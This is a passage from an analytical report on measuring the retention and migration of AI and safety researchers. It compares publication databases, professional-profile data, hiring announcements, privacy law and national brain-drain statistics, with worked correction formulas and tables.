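Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared OpenAlex with publication lists for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They prepared the lists with help from a language model that could search the web. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars had more than one profile and 72 had none, compared with 54 and 108 of the American scholars.

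Results also varied by field. In information and electronics, the field closest to AI, OpenAlex found more than 90 percent of scholars' papers, clearly more than in the other two fields (mathematics and physics, and life sciences). Precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to the person, was lower in all three regions. Precision matters more for false exits, because a stranger's paper adds the stranger's employer to the profile.

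Zhao and Chen also found wrong publication years in 162 of 463 papers. A one-year error can put two jobs in the wrong order. But they sampled corresponding authors in leading journals, so the results may not hold for AI researchers who mostly publish preprints and conference papers.

*What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026) checked databases' attributions of papers against the publication records of 30 universities. The records confirmed 50.4 percent of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the universities' researchers, compared with 69.6 percent for a rival database, Dimensions. An unconfirmed attribution may still be correct, because the university may not have recorded the paper yet.

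Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions. Its online presentation of the findings, *Who wrote what?*, links them to an upcoming Dimensions update. The test may also favour Dimensions because universities can use Dimensions to find papers for their records, whereas OpenAlex is not among the documented sources. The gap between the two databases may therefore be exaggerated, but this is unlikely to explain all the unconfirmed papers in OpenAlex. Borrego and Urbano looked up their own profiles and found eight false past institutions on one and 11 on the other.

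All but two of Porter's 30 universities are in mainly English-speaking research systems. Errors are probably more common on teams with many Chinese or Korean names. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes an OpenAlex profile with a Chinese name and 19,030 publications, which must combine many people. Harzing's *The myth of the academic superstar* (2026) examined a Web of Science ranking that groups authors by surname and initials. Of the 1,000 most productive "academics" in that ranking, 87.8 percent had names of Chinese origin, and most of these entries combined several people.

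OpenAlex uses more information than surnames and initials, so it should do better than that ranking. But the basic difficulty is the same, and it also affects South Korea's model teams, because about half of Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park.

Merged profiles create moves that never happened. Software can also split one author into several profiles, which hides real moves. The program that Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used tended to do this to authors with East Asian names. It is important to find out which error is more common in a database before using it.

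Even if a profile contains the right papers, the institution can be wrong. Authors write their affiliations in many ways (the University of British Columbia appears in almost 200,000 versions), and software must match each version to an official list of organisations. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* puts precision above 98 percent for most academic institutions and estimates that the software finds more than 90 percent of the affiliations it should.

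Even a low error rate per paper can produce errors in many authors' career histories. The median DeepSeek author had 24 publications. If each publication has an independent 2 percent chance of a wrong institution, about 38 percent of authors with 24 publications will have at least one error. Many of the wrong institutions will be in the right country, but measures such as "ever had a US affiliation" become less reliable the more someone publishes.

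The same account describes larger problems with companies and small institutes, which often have short names and few papers. The software once linked a US biotechnology firm to a Russian research institute with a similar acronym because the firm was not on the official list. OpenAlex checked 192 organisations that appear on government security lists and removed 6,191 wrong links. A researcher who joins a new startup or national safety institute may likewise seem to have no employer, or the wrong one, until the organisation is on the official list.

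OpenAlex also keeps changing its profiles. In October 2024, Priem, who runs OpenAlex, told users that adding ORCID data had caused errors that spread from one profile to another (*recent bugs in name disambiguation*, 2024). Priem expected a fix in January 2025, the month before Zegart and Johnston collected their data. But by April 2026, OpenAlex had split about 3.2 million profiles that combined different people and was still working on the problem (*Q2 2026 Town Hall*, 2026).

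These corrections are welcome, but they can look like career moves. If researchers download the data in 2025 and again in 2026, some people will seem to change countries only because OpenAlex corrected their profiles. To avoid this, they should take the affiliations for both years from the same version of the database.

### Correcting for false exits

Suppose the data show 22 percent of a team leaving the country. To estimate how many really left, you need to know how often the data are right about people who leave and about people who stay. Sensitivity is the share of real leavers who appear as leavers in the data. Specificity is the share of real stayers who appear as stayers. The observed rate is a mixture of real exits and false ones:

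observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity is 0.85, the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.65, or about 11 percent, half the observed rate. The 0.80 is an assumption. The 0.85 is pessimistic because it is roughly the specificity in the DeepSeek sample if all 30 people abroad were false exits.

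Fairly accurate data can still be far off because many more people stay than leave, so even a small error rate among those who stay produces many false exits. In a group of 1,000 people with these rates, about 108 leave, and 86 of them appear as leavers. But 134 of the 892 people who stay also appear as leavers, so more than half of the 220 exits in the data never happened.

The result depends heavily on specificity:

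| Specificity | True rate if the data show 22% leaving (sensitivity 0.80) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% |
| 0.85 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 23% |
| 1.00 | 28% |

At a specificity of 0.78, the data would wrongly record 22 percent of the researchers who stayed as having left, so the observed exit rate would be 22 percent even if nobody had left. With perfect specificity, the true rate would be higher than 22 percent, because the data still miss a fifth of the people who leave.

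On a small team, chance makes the result even less certain. If 11 of 50 people appear to have left, the observed rate is 22 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 13 to 35 percent. The correction lowers the estimate to 11 percent and widens the interval to between zero and 31 percent, even if we know the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely for everyone, which will not be true on a team with both common and rare names. It corrects only the overall rate, so it cannot show which of the 11 people really left.

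### Late papers and silence

Papers usually give the employer for whom the author did the work, and they can come out long after the author has left. The following case is invented:

| Date | What happens | Latest affiliation in the data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The researcher leaves a university for a frontier lab | University |
| October 2025 | A paper from the old job comes out | University |
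| 2026 | The researcher publishes nothing | University |
| February 2027 | The researcher's first paper from the lab comes out | Frontier lab |

The data would date this move almost two years too late. Until then, someone who looks only at the latest affiliation would think the researcher was still at the university. Someone who treats a year without papers as inactivity would think the researcher had left research, when they were working at a frontier lab. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues note that their method cannot identify a migrant who publishes nothing in the year after the move.

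Paper affiliations miss a move if the new employer never publishes the researcher's work. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, because someone who tests unreleased models for a company or government may work on safety full-time but write only internal reports, while a colleague who becomes a university lecturer will probably keep publishing. Paper data thus tend to overstate the share of people who go to universities and understate the share who go to companies and government bodies. They can also make field retention look too low, because some people who disappear from the data are still doing safety work.

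The catalogue also has delays. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, a user who compared two versions of OpenAlex six months apart found that the number of publications for 2024 had grown by about 19 percent. A study that uses data up to last month will miss many recent papers, and people who have just moved may have only one or two papers from the new job to begin with. Ending the study period at least a year before the download date is safer, although the results will be older.

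OpenAlex lists some papers without their authors' employers. More than 60 percent of its records lack some or all institutional information, according to a 2024 study that Borrego and Urbano cite. The problem is worst for older papers and for the social sciences and humanities, so the figure for recent AI papers may be lower.

AI researchers often publish on arXiv, a free archive of preprints, but until recently there was no open set of affiliations for all of its papers. COMET (2026), a project to improve data about publications, used a small language model to extract affiliations from the papers, up to December 2025. This should help, except where a technical report lists many contributors under only the company's name, without showing who was an employee, an intern or an outside partner.

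### Checking the results

For a team of 60 or fewer, one person can probably check everyone in a few days, and the results will be better than any statistical correction. The first check is whether each profile seems to belong to one person. Unrelated names, unrelated research topics and a very long list of employers are warning signs. Porter treats a profile with more than 40 institutions as a combination of different people, and also tried a stricter limit of 20.

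These errors are not hard to find. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) reports that a colleague checked a few papers and found that OpenAlex had combined someone who wrote a paper on metal alloys with a biomedical researcher. The profile had the biomedical researcher's ORCID.

A few such cases may not matter in a large study, but even one would matter in a cohort of 24 people. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), which mapped collaboration in transport research, found 164 suspected cases of one person split between profiles, but correcting them all would have added at most 0.15 percent to the number of links between authors.

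The next step is to check the researcher's ORCID record, which can give dates of employment. OpenAlex estimates that ORCID data are right about 95 percent of the time, so it is worth confirming that the record includes the model report or another paper that is certainly theirs. We can't infer anything from an empty record, because many researchers never fill theirs in.

Personal websites and team pages are often more up to date than papers, as with the Apertus contributor who appears to have joined Anthropic. Professional profiles are also useful for checking affiliations. OpenAIRE, a European research catalogue, has author profiles too, but it takes some of its affiliations from OpenAlex, so the two can contain the same errors.

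Someone should check every apparent exit against the PDF of the first paper that lists the new employer. OpenAlex advises users to compare its match with the original affiliation text. The PDF will show whether the employer is listed, whether it is listed for this author or a co-author, and whether, according to a footnote, the author did the work elsewhere. If the only evidence of a move is a hospital affiliation that does not appear in the PDF, the person should count as a stayer or as untraced, depending on the other evidence.

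For a larger team, people can check a random sample by hand and use it to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The sample has to be fairly large and include apparent stayers as well as apparent leavers, because people who moved and stopped publishing will be among the apparent stayers. Suppose the checkers find 40 people who really stayed, and OpenAlex is right about 36 of them. Specificity is then 0.90, with a 95 percent interval from 0.77 to 0.96. If the data show 22 percent leaving and sensitivity is 0.80, the true rate could be anything from zero to 24 percent. With 200 stayers and the same share of errors, the range would be 11 to 21 percent. Few regional model projects have 200 safety researchers, so looking everyone up by hand usually makes more sense.

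## What can professional profiles and hiring announcements show?

Professional profiles list employers, job titles and dates even for people who publish nothing, so they cover many of the moves that papers miss. For example, a safety tester who joins a frontier lab and never publishes again may well update a LinkedIn profile within weeks. Companies collect hundreds of millions of these profiles and sell statistics based on them. News reports and personal posts about new jobs are a third source, with more detail about far fewer people.

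### How firms turn profiles into job histories

Revelio Labs is one of the largest sellers of professional profile data. Its database has more than 1.1 billion profiles and is updated monthly, according to *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue entry from WRDS, a data service for universities.

The first step is to remove fake and duplicate profiles. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which covers its US statistics, describes software that checks for signs of a fake profile, such as too few connections for a senior person, very frequent job changes or numbers in a name. To find duplicates without comparing every pair of profiles, which would take too long, the software groups profiles with similar names, education and work history, compares them within each group, and merges those that are similar enough.

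Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains how the company's software matches employers and classifies jobs. The software gives "BofA" and "Bank of America" the same company code. A subsidiary has its own code but by default counts as part of its parent, so a move from NAVER Cloud to NAVER would not look like a departure. To classify a job, the software uses the person's current and earlier titles, skills, job descriptions and connections. It may classify a "manager" who used to write software and has many technical contacts as a technical manager.

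Revelio then adjusts for people without profiles. If 90 percent of engineers in the United States have one, each engineer in the data counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 people. If 25 percent of nurses in Germany have one, each counts as four. Revelio has detailed official figures on occupations only for the United States. For other countries, it multiplies a rate for the occupation by a rate for the country, which assumes the two are independent. The result could be quite wrong for AI engineers in a country where few people use LinkedIn but most AI engineers do.

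Finally, Revelio Labs corrects for late updates. It compares old copies of the data with newer ones to see how many moves usually appear late, then adds an estimate of the moves still missing from recent months. Because of these adjustments, it reports staff numbers, arrivals and departures as decimals. Decimals are fine for a country, but an estimate that 0.7 people left a team of ten is of little use, so anyone studying such a team needs the individual records.

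Revelio has checked its US totals against official statistics. The monthly changes in its employment estimates follow the government's survey of employers fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.74 or 0.80 (the methodology gives both). This doesn't show that the software tracks each person correctly, because errors about individuals can cancel out in national totals.

Zeki, a British company, first finds people through their contributions to AI research, datasets or models, rather than through their profiles, and then reconstructs their careers. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Bordoloi (2025) that the company uses more than 30,000 sources and over 50 kinds of information about each person, and that AI helps match the records. Hurd also said that Zeki can predict whether someone may leave a job in the next six months, and that its customers include leading AI companies.

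Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, used a version of Zeki's data that covers 658,000 people in 21 countries, not including China, according to the report's appendix. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reported that an earlier edition of the data covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries. Totals from different editions are therefore not directly comparable.

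When a career record has no end date for the latest job, Zeki assumes that the person is still in the same place. This avoids counting people as gone merely because they haven't updated a profile, but it misses some real departures, the opposite error from the false exits in OpenAlex. For example, a researcher who moved from Seoul to California last year without updating their profile will still count as living in Seoul. Country retention may therefore look too high, especially in the most recent year.

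### How well does LinkedIn cover countries with regional models?

LinkedIn is the main source of public profiles, but its coverage varies widely by country. In the United States, Revelio has profiles from LinkedIn and similar sites for about 65 percent of the workforce. In Japan and South Korea, the share of people with a LinkedIn account is much smaller.

| Country | Date | LinkedIn members | Share of population |
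|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Early 2025 | 4.90 million | 4% |
| Japan | June 2026 | 6.21 million | 5% |
| South Korea | March 2024 | 4.14 million | About 8% |

The Japanese figures come from DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) and NapoleonCat (2026), and the Korean figure comes from Statista's *LinkedIn user number South Korea 2024, by age group* (2024). DataReportal warns that LinkedIn counts everyone who has registered, including people who no longer use the site.

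As a rule of thumb, the OECD's AI observatory considers LinkedIn's coverage of a country good enough if members make up at least 40 percent of the labour force, according to its notes on *LinkedIn data*. India falls below that threshold. Japan and South Korea, with labour forces of about 70 million and 30 million, fall far below it, at roughly 9 and 14 percent even if every member has a job. LinkedIn's contribution to the *AI Index Report* includes South Korea, India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, but not Japan.

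AI researchers are more likely to have a profile than the average worker, so coverage of a Japanese or Korean model team is probably much better than these figures suggest. The larger problem is that people who want to work abroad have more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile than people who plan to stay. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers have moved abroad, and 90 percent of them have a profile, compared with 40 percent of the 80 who stayed. You would find 18 people abroad and 32 at home, so 36 percent would appear to have left, when the true figure is 20 percent.

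Weighting can correct this if the firm knows that only 40 percent of AI researchers at home have profiles. Revelio has to estimate that rate from general figures for the occupation and the country. With a fixed cohort, it is safer to keep the 50 people without profiles in the calculation as untraced. The share abroad could then be anywhere from 18 to 68 percent, a very wide range but one that includes the true share.

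Uneven coverage may also affect Zeki's figures. Stanford HAI reports Zeki's 2025 counts of leading AI authors and inventors as about 6,610 in Singapore, 6,280 in Japan and 5,960 in South Korea. Japan has about 20 times as many people as Singapore. Singapore has an unusual concentration of AI research, but I would be surprised if that explained the whole difference per person.

 This matters most for Japanese projects, where a low number of recorded departures may only mean that few people are in the data.

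### What the Google DeepMind figures add

Profiles can show hiring and departures that papers miss, as in Zeki's work on Google DeepMind. Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. During this period, the lab tightened its publication rules and began to delay some papers by six months, which would make moves harder to follow through affiliations on papers.

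Profiles also show where people went. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent joined Anthropic, 21 percent Meta and 14 percent OpenAI. These percentages cover only people who left, so they don't measure what share of DeepMind's staff joined Anthropic.

The ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company is hiring, so it is not a retention rate either. In this invented example, three labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers, and everyone who leaves was there at the start.

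| Lab | Hires | Departures | Hires per departure | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 90% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 2 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 50 | 2 | 95% |

Labs A and B keep the same share of their staff, although their ratios differ as much as DeepMind's did between 2023 and 2026. Lab C has a much lower ratio than lab A but keeps more people.

To get from the ratio to a departure rate, you also need to know how fast the lab grew:

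departures as a share of starting staff = growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27 percent a year. If growth was 27 percent in both periods, departures rose from about 2.5 percent of staff a year to 27 percent. But if growth slowed to 2.5 percent by 2026, departures stayed at 2.5 percent. Growth probably did not slow that much, so the departure rate has probably risen, though the ratio alone can't show by how much. The staff Nolan interviewed also described a run of exits. The last figure is provisional because Zeki compiled the data in August, before the quarter ended.

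Other published measures have similar limits. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. DeepMind's share could fall without any departures if rivals hired more. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. This comparison leaves out engineers who stayed or went elsewhere.

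Revelio publishes an attrition rate, which is closer to what we need. It divides departures over 12 months by the average number of staff. But it counts someone who joins in March and leaves in October as a departure, even though that person was never in a cohort that started in January.

Zeki does have one retention figure for a fixed group. It counted 29 named authors on the paper that introduced AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. About five years after the paper came out, 13 had left the company and 16, or 55 percent, were still there. The share still working on the project is probably much lower, because DeepMind had reportedly moved most of the original authors to other work in the previous year. AlphaFold2 is neither a language model nor a safety project, so the figure is useful here mainly as an example of the right kind of measure.

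### What profiles hide

Several frontier labs call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff", a title even vaguer than "research engineer", whatever they work on. Zeki includes people with this title in its DeepMind analysis, which makes sense for counting technical staff but doesn't help to find the safety researchers among them.

The categories in commercial data don't help much in identifying safety researchers. Revelio's US statistics use only broad occupational groups, which put safety researchers together with web developers. Lightcast, which analyses job advertisements, recognises "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment" as skills, but according to the *AI Index Report* it files them under ethics, governance and regulation. It files reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models to refuse harmful requests, under robotics.

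The definition of an AI worker also affects who is counted. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the AI development workforce is smaller and more specialised than earlier work suggested. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, used Revelio's data to identify about 1.6 million AI professionals and sorted them by how technical their work was. The top category requires work with deep learning, the method behind modern language models. A linguist who writes refusal data in Khmer might fall into the lowest category or be missing from the data.

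Interface used a language model to classify profiles. The model was right on 80 percent of the 100 profiles that people had also classified by hand (95 percent interval, about 71 to 87 percent). Interface considers this accurate enough for totals, but not for individuals. At that rate, the model would misclassify about five people in a cohort of 24. The study also required at least 1,000 people per country, far more than any model team has.

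Even an accurate profile may not show a change of task, because the employer and title can stay the same. Profiles are therefore best for measuring country retention, weaker for project retention and weakest for field retention.

Late updates are a problem for all three. People may wait months before they add a new job, especially after a layoff, and data companies check each profile only from time to time. A late update can still give the correct date of the move, so it is worth looking everyone up again six months later.

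Revelio's US statistics exclude interns, full-time students, freelancers, people on leave and anyone at a company with fewer than five profiles. A researcher who left to found a startup with two friends would therefore not be counted.

### Why announcements are a biased sample

A researcher's post about joining a lab's safety team gives the employer, the approximate date and the kind of work, details that a profile can leave unclear. Such a post is often the best evidence for checking one person's move.

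Announcements are a poor way to estimate how many people move. Newspapers report on founders, famous researchers and people with very large pay offers. They rarely report that a safety tester has taken a job at a bank, and almost never that someone has stayed. They cover moves from a Korean project to OpenAI, but a move to another Korean company may appear only in a professional profile. A collection of announcements will therefore make the people who move look more senior than they are and overstate the share who go to frontier labs.

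The results also depend heavily on how someone searches. Keenable, a service that searches the web and writes reports automatically, produced two reports on 26 August 2026 about researchers who had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026) listed 20 moves, including eight from OpenAI to Meta and one from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI. *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026) listed 25, including two from OpenAI to Meta and six from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI.

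Two days later, Keenable's *OpenAI supplied over half of every lab-to-lab researcher move* (2026) found 31 moves. In early September, Keenable's *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* (2026) found 36 and attributed half to DeepMind. Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025* (2026), also from September, found 42, even though it required more than one source for each move.

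The reports differ partly because they use different definitions. For example, the second counted newly founded labs, and the fourth covered a fixed list of eight companies. A few extra days of news cannot explain differences this large. None of the reports is good evidence about the moves, and Keenable warns that automatic extraction may contain errors.

All five lists are also tiny compared with the workforce. If only 5 percent of the 20,900 people in Zeki's analysis changed jobs in a year, there would be more than 1,000 moves. Smaller regional projects get less press coverage, so an even smaller share of their moves probably becomes public.

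Hiring announcements work better for tracing a fixed list of researchers than for compiling one, because a sample drawn from announcements leaves out everyone who stayed. If you start with 24 names and search for each in the same way, including in the local language, a person with no announcement remains on the list as untraced.

### What may you collect and publish?

Information about a named person's job is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if that person made it public, so a study needs a legal basis for using it. The GDPR applies to organisations based in the EU wherever the people they study live, and can apply to organisations elsewhere that monitor people in the EU. Switzerland has its own data protection law, which matters for studying Apertus researchers.

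Private organisations would usually rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for using personal data. They need a genuine purpose, they may use only the data necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the study must not outweigh it. A count of how many researchers left a publicly funded project has a good chance of passing this test, but a public list of who may be about to resign would probably fail. Public universities often rely on their research task in the public interest instead.

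The GDPR's research provisions make it easier to reuse data collected for another purpose and to keep it for longer, but researchers still need a legal basis. The provisions can also excuse researchers from informing each person if this would take disproportionate effort, though this is hard to argue for 24 people whose email addresses are easy to find. Guessing ethnic origin from names, as Revelio does for some of its statistics, raises further problems because the GDPR gives data on ethnic origin special protection.

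South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also allows some use of personal data without consent. In 2016 the country's Supreme Court ruled against a law professor who had sued over companies collecting and selling his public career details. It held that separate consent was unnecessary for uses that someone who publishes such details could be expected to accept. The act also lets researchers use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, without consent for statistics and scientific research, but it bans attempts to identify the people in the data.

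LinkedIn's terms are a separate matter, because they are a contract. They forbid members to copy profiles with software such as crawlers or browser extensions. Three cases show how the law and the terms interact:

| Case | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (United States) | Copied public profiles and sold employers predictions of which staff might leave | An appeals court found in 2022 that copying public pages probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. |
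| Kaspr (France) | Sold contact details of LinkedIn users through a browser extension | The data protection authority, CNIL, fined it €240,000 in December 2024, partly for collecting details that users had chosen to hide from the general public. |
| Proxycurl (United States) | Sold profile data that, according to LinkedIn, it had collected through fake accounts | LinkedIn sued in January 2025, and the company closed that July. |

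The appeals court in hiQ dealt mainly with one American law, and hiQ still lost on the contract claim, so the case doesn't prove that collecting public profiles is legal, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Kaspr is more relevant to a European study. It suggests that researchers should leave out anything a person shows only to connections, even if a member of the research team is one.

Researchers who buy data still have these duties. Zeki says that it collects nothing from behind a login and that outside lawyers assess its suppliers, but the buyer still needs a legal basis. For a small cohort, reading personal websites, team pages and public profiles by hand carries less legal risk than collecting them automatically. A university's data protection officer should review the plan before collection starts.

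### Why removing names does not protect a team of ten

Suppose a study reports, without giving names, that one of a team's ten safety researchers, a doctoral student, joined a frontier lab abroad in 2026. If the project's technical report names the team, a reader could look up all ten in an afternoon. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so omitting the names would do little to make the data anonymous.

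A table can reveal something about people even if nobody knows which row is theirs. If it shows that all three of a project's red-teamers have left safety work, anyone who knows their names will conclude that each of them has left, and the table may be wrong.

Another risk is that readers can work out an unpublished figure by subtraction. If four projects together lost 12 people to frontier labs, and three of them report a total of 11, the fourth must have lost one. The same can happen when a study publishes new figures each year and only one number changes.

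For a team of ten, project retention is usually safe to publish, because anyone can already estimate it from the contributor lists. Destinations need more care, but they can go into a combined table for several projects if each category has at least, say, five people and no breakdown lets readers subtract one team from the total. Broad categories such as "another employer in the same country" are safer than company names, and two-year periods are safer than months.

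A combined table cannot show that one project lost most of its staff to a single lab, which its funder may want to know. To report more detail, the study team could ask the people concerned for consent, or describe only moves that people have announced themselves. The team should keep the list of names separate from the career data, restrict access to it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Letting people check their own entries before publication also helps, since they are the most likely to notice an exit recorded in error.

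## Do national figures show a brain drain of AI researchers?

The available national figures show that South Korea and India are losing AI workers and the United Arab Emirates is gaining them, while sources disagree on Singapore. No source separates out safety researchers. National figures cover tens of thousands of people, so they avoid the privacy problem that arises with a ten-person team. They also fit the definition of brain drain better than a retention rate does, because they count arrivals as well as departures.

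### The Bank of Korea study

South Korea has several regional model projects, and its central bank has studied the country's AI workers in unusual detail. The Bank of Korea's *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (2025) covers about 1.1 million people who had worked in Korea since 2010 and more than 10 million entries in their job histories. The data come from LinkedIn profiles compiled by Revelio Labs, according to Seo's *Low pay for AI talent is driving skilled workers overseas, BOK warns*. The study counts anyone with at least one AI skill on their profile as an AI worker. These skills include big data and cloud computing as well as deep learning, so most of those counted probably do not train models or do research.

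On this definition, Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, compared with 780,000 in the United States, 110,000 in Britain and 70,000 in France, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). Another 11,000 or so from Korea were working abroad. More AI workers left Korea than arrived in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020. This is fairly good evidence that the net loss is lasting.

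The size of the loss is less clear. Newspapers reported the 11,000 as about 16 percent of the country's AI workers, but 11,000 is 19 percent of 57,000. The 16 percent makes sense only if the 57,000 are the people working in Korea and the 11,000 come on top:

11,000 ÷ (57,000 + 11,000) = 16.2 percent

So about one in six AI workers in the data was abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *"They Might All Be Lost Abroad"... With Only a 6% Salary Premium* (2025) also reports that AI skills raise the probability of working abroad by 27 percentage points. That can't be the simple difference between AI workers and others, because the same article puts that difference at 6 points. The Bank may have meant a 27 percent increase, after adjusting for education and other characteristics.

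A 6-point difference implies that about 10 percent of the other workers in the data were abroad too. If the same were true of Korea's whole labour force of about 30 million, roughly three million people would be working overseas, far more than seems plausible. LinkedIn probably over-represents people who have moved abroad, so the 16 percent for AI workers is probably too high as well. The gap between the two groups is more informative because the bias affects both, though perhaps not equally.

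The study draws its 11,000 from people who have worked in Korea. They could include an Indian engineer who spent two years at a Korean company and then went home, which would make the brain drain look larger. The study would miss a Korean who took a doctorate in California and stayed there without ever working in Korea, which would make the brain drain look smaller.

The 11,000 also built up over many years. Among workers who changed jobs in 2024, 1.4 percent of those in AI moved abroad, compared with 0.8 percent of the others. Even if all 57,000 had changed jobs that year, only about 800 would have left at that rate. Far more people consider leaving. In a separate Bank of Korea survey, 42.9 percent of respondents in science and engineering were considering a job abroad within three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *They Offer Twice the Salary, How Can They Refuse?*.

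### Does low pay explain the departures?

The Bank estimates that AI workers in Korea earn about 6 percent more than other workers there. The premium is about 25 percent in the United States, 18 percent in Canada and 15 percent in Britain, France and Australia. Oh Sam-il, who heads the Bank's employment research team, sees a link between pay and moves abroad and blames the low premium partly on Korea's rigid wage structure.

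These premiums compare workers within a country, so they do not show how much a Korean would gain by moving. Suppose ordinary workers earn 100 in Korea and 150 in the United States. AI workers would then earn 106 and about 188, so moving would raise an ordinary worker's pay by 50 percent and an AI worker's by 77 percent. The premiums can therefore help explain why AI workers leave more often than other workers, but much of the gain from moving comes from the general pay gap between the two countries.

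The 6 percent figure is uncertain. LinkedIn profiles do not normally list salaries, so it presumably depends on estimates of what people in similar jobs earn. The Asia Business Daily reports that small and medium-sized Korean companies told the Bank they already pay a 13.8 percent premium and would go up to 18.2 percent. The 6 and 13.8 percent figures may describe different workers, since a company asked about AI staff may think of specialists, while the 57,000 include anyone with one AI skill.

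### How do other countries compare?

The AI Index and the OECD's AI observatory, OECD.AI, publish LinkedIn figures on the net migration of AI talent (arrivals minus departures). LinkedIn counts someone as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have had an AI job, according to the appendix from Stanford HAI. If one of them changes their profile location from Paris to London, LinkedIn counts a departure from France and an arrival in Britain. It divides a country's net flow for the year by the number of LinkedIn members there in any occupation, then multiplies by 10,000.

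The AI Index also includes Zeki's figures on AI authors and inventors, a much smaller group. Zeki's count for South Korea is about a tenth of the Bank of Korea's.

The economy chapter from Stanford HAI contains two charts of LinkedIn migration. One ranks the top 15 countries, and the other follows 50 countries over several years. Both give figures for 2025, but the figures differ:

| Country | LinkedIn, ranking chart (per 10,000 members) | LinkedIn, trend chart (per 10,000 members) | Zeki (12-month average) |
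|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 | 6.52 | 2.58 |
| Switzerland | 1.72 | 2.45 | 0.25 |
| Singapore | 1.36 | 0.90 | −2.58 |
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 | 26.00 |
| South Korea | Not in top 15 | −0.35 | −1.75 |
| India | Not in top 15 | −1.28 | −16.92 |
| Japan | No data | No data | 0.00 |

The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported the 4.40 figure in June. By November the Korean news site AI Post was reporting 6.52 from OECD.AI, so the trend chart matches the figures OECD.AI later had online. Other countries' figures changed more. Canada's gain is 1.23 in the ranking chart and 0.07 in the trend chart, and Germany's is 0.17 in the ranking and 1.09 in the trend chart. Ireland is fourth in the trend chart, with 2.48, but does not appear in the ranking. The appendix gives yet another figure for the United States, 1.07.

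Stanford HAI does not explain the differences. LinkedIn may have recalculated the flows as members updated their profiles, or the charts may cover slightly different periods. Either way, a reader who compares one year's ranking with the next could mistake a revision in the data for a change in migration.

For Japan, HolonIQ's *Net migration flows per 10,000 LinkedIn members with AI skills in Japan* (2025) gives an older LinkedIn series, which starts with a net loss of 0.3 per 10,000 members in 2019 and shows a turnaround by 2023. Zeki's figure of zero for 2025 is hard to interpret because the data appear to include few people in Japan.

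### What does −16.9 mean?

India has the largest net loss in Zeki's data. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reported it as −16.9 without a unit. ThePrint also reported that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, but a net figure cannot show that, since another country could have both more departures and more arrivals. The data do not include China.

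Stanford HAI's chart is labelled as a 12-month rolling average, with no unit given. Every value is a whole number of twelfths: India's −16.92 is −203 ÷ 12, and Korea's −1.75 is −21 ÷ 12. Averaging whole numbers of people over 12 months would produce this pattern, so the unit is almost certainly people per month. That would mean India had a net loss of about 203 people in the year, out of 50,460.

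Once the unit is known, both sources can be put on the same scale. Zeki's figure has to be multiplied by 12 and divided by the number of people Zeki counts in the country, while LinkedIn's has to be divided by AI workers instead of all members. In Korea, for example, AI talent makes up 1.05 percent of LinkedIn members, or 105 in every 10,000, so a loss of 0.35 per 10,000 members is a loss of about 33 per 10,000 AI workers.

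| Country | Net flow per 10,000 AI workers, LinkedIn trend chart | Net flow per 10,000 authors and inventors, Zeki |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | about +930 | +100 |
| Switzerland | +196 | +3 |
| United States | +105 | +14 |
| Singapore | +49 | −47 |
| South Korea | −33 | −35 |
| India | −127 | −40 |

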